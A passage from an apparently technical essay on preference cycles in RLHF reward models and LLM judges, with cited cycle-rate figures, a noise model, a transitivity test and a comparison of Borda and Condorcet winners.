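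Sampling noise can't explain these cycles, since each reward function always gives a response the same score. Each function ranks responses consistently, so the cycles come entirely from combining the five. But the functions are learned, and their preferences often don't match the human annotations. When the vote is three to two, an error in one function can reverse it. Errors could have created many of the cycles and hidden others. Developers could retrain the five functions from different random starting points and count only the cycles that reappear.

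Even perfect reward functions would measure conflict between criteria, such as helpfulness and brevity, rather than disagreement between people. Measuring that conflict is the right test for a developer who trains on a list of written principles, but it provides little evidence of how often users' preferences form cycles.

### Language-model judges

Developers often replace human judges with a language model. A cycle in the preferences then comes from a single judge, which breaks the assumption that every judge has a ranking.

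*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two judges on the instructions in AlpacaEval. For each instruction, each judge compared every pair of three models' answers twice in each order, and the results were averaged. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) used SummEval, a dataset of machine-written summaries. For each of 30 documents, four judges each compared every pair of eight summaries three times. The SummEval figures below are for coherence.

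| Judge | Dataset | Triples that form a cycle | Prompts or documents with a cycle | Error rate that would produce as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | SummEval | 0.8% | 33% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | SummEval | 1.4% | 47% | 1.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | SummEval | 2.2% | 50% | 2.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | SummEval | 4.1% | 50% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 4.0–8.5% | 4.0–8.5% | 4.2–9.3% |
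| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 21–23% | 21–23% | 30–35% |

The last column is a simple check on whether noise could explain the cycles. Suppose a judge has a true ranking A, B, C but gets each comparison wrong with probability e. A cycle appears if the judge is wrong only about A and C, or wrong about both other pairs and right about A and C. The probability of a cycle is therefore e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e). A judge that tossed a coin every time would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not far from guessing. Quite small error rates would be enough to explain the other judges' cycles. Their actual error rates may be higher, because mistakes are most likely between responses next to each other in the ranking, and swapping two neighbours doesn't create a cycle.

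*Who can we trust?* (2026) describes cycles as a pervasive problem for language-model judges. That description seems fairer if one counts documents than if one counts triples. Eight summaries contain 56 triples, so a judge can be consistent on over 99% of triples and still produce a cycle for a third of the documents. Longer lists of summaries raise the share of documents with a cycle, even if the judge does not change. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, any cycle implies a cycle of three, so the share of cyclic triples captures the problem and is easier to compare between studies.

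Gupta and Kumar call the cycles "sparse noise" but also say they are not random, because a few documents contain most of them. In the worst case, 30% of Mistral's triples were cyclic, more than coin tosses would produce on average. But random errors would also cluster in this way, since judges make more of them when the summaries are nearly equal in quality, which Gupta and Kumar say is typical of these documents.

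The first description is based on a repair test. For each judge, the test reversed the fewest preferences needed to remove every cycle, then compared the resulting ranking of the eight summarisation systems with the human one. The repaired ranking was closer to the human ranking than a ranking by win rate was for one judge, further away for another and equally close for two. Each difference amounts to one pair of systems out of 28, so the test provides little evidence either way.

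Some of the errors are systematic. Xu and colleagues find that judges' bias towards a response's position in the prompt is an important cause of cycles, but not the only one. With GPT-4-Turbo, cycles were about twice as common when the three models were similar in quality as when they were clearly different. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models they compared when they averaged over all the instructions. The ranking still changed with the choice of baseline model, which can happen when majority preferences form a ranking but don't fit the Bradley-Terry model.

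A stronger judge usually produces fewer cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 2% for GPT-4o's labels on the preference dataset Nectar, and finds that GPT-4o is more consistent than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. But when judges reasoned step by step before ranking pairs, they became more accurate and less transitive. A low cycle rate is also not proof of good judgement, because a judge that always preferred the longer response would never produce a cycle.

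*Voting with the Graph* (2025) proposes a filter that removes cycles, treating them as mostly random measurement error. The paper acknowledges that the filter may discard valid judgements, because preferences can be truly cyclic when responses have different strengths, such as accuracy and creativity. It suggests checking whether the same cyclic pattern recurs across samples, which random errors would rarely produce.

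### Cycles in human choices

Papers on preference optimisation often cite human studies as evidence that preference cycles occur, but they usually don't report how often. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard for cycles in real-world data. Pásztor and colleagues cite a 2022 working paper by Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani on identifying non-transitive preferences. A majority cycle can arise even when each person's choices are consistent, so only a cycle in one person's own choices undermines the assumption that each judge has a ranking.

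There is a simple way to tell them apart. Consider the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A". Any ranking agrees with at least one of them and at most two. If every judge answers according to a ranking, the sum

p(A ≻ B) + p(B ≻ C) + p(C ≻ A)

must therefore lie between 1 and 2. In Population 2 it is exactly 2, the most cyclic that a population of consistent judges can be. A sum above 2 means that some judges have cyclic preferences of their own.

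Random mistakes can produce a sum above 2 only if judges make more mistakes on one pair than on the other two combined. If every pair has the same error rate e, mistakes lower a true sum of 2 to 2 − e. The test also needs enough answers to estimate the three probabilities accurately, and the same population must judge all three pairs. If experts compare A with B while novices compare B with C, the sum can exceed 2 even though everyone is consistent.

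The test also works for a single person or language model that answers each question many times. The sum will stay within the limits even if the judge's ranking varies from one occasion to the next. In experiments on human choice, a person who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may therefore be switching between three ordinary rankings.

### When the Borda and Condorcet winners differ

Cycle rates don't measure how often RLHF and NLHF choose different responses. Population 1 has no cycle, yet RLHF picks B and NLHF picks A.

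The impartial culture model gives a rough comparison of the two problems. With three responses, a very large number of judges and all pairs equally common, there is a cycle 8.8% of the time, and a Condorcet winner without the highest Borda score another 9.0% of the time. Even in this model, which is known for producing cycles, RLHF misses an existing winner about as often as no winner exists. Both figures depend on near-ties, so the 9.0% is no better than the 8.8% as an estimate for real judges. But it suggests that counting only cycles misses about half of the cases in which the two methods differ.

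Gupta and Kumar's comparison of ranking rules provides some indirect evidence. They ranked the eight systems by win rate, which is a Borda rule, and by the Schulze rule, which is Condorcet consistent. For two of the four judges, the two rules agreed equally well with the human ranking. For the other two, the agreement differed, so the rules must have ordered at least one pair of systems differently. For every judge, the Bradley-Terry fit agreed with the human ranking exactly as well as win rate did, as expected from the Borda theorem. However, each ranking is of whole systems by a single judge, and the agreement scores don't show whether first place changed.

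For a direct measurement, researchers would compare every pair in a fixed set of responses to each prompt, then check whether the response with the highest Borda score is the Condorcet winner. Pásztor and colleagues' graphs of 20 responses already contain the comparisons needed to do this for their preference model. With human judges, researchers would also have to resample the judges and count only the disagreements that persist, because a 51% majority in a small panel could easily produce a false disagreement. The result would also depend on which responses were in the set, because Borda scores do.
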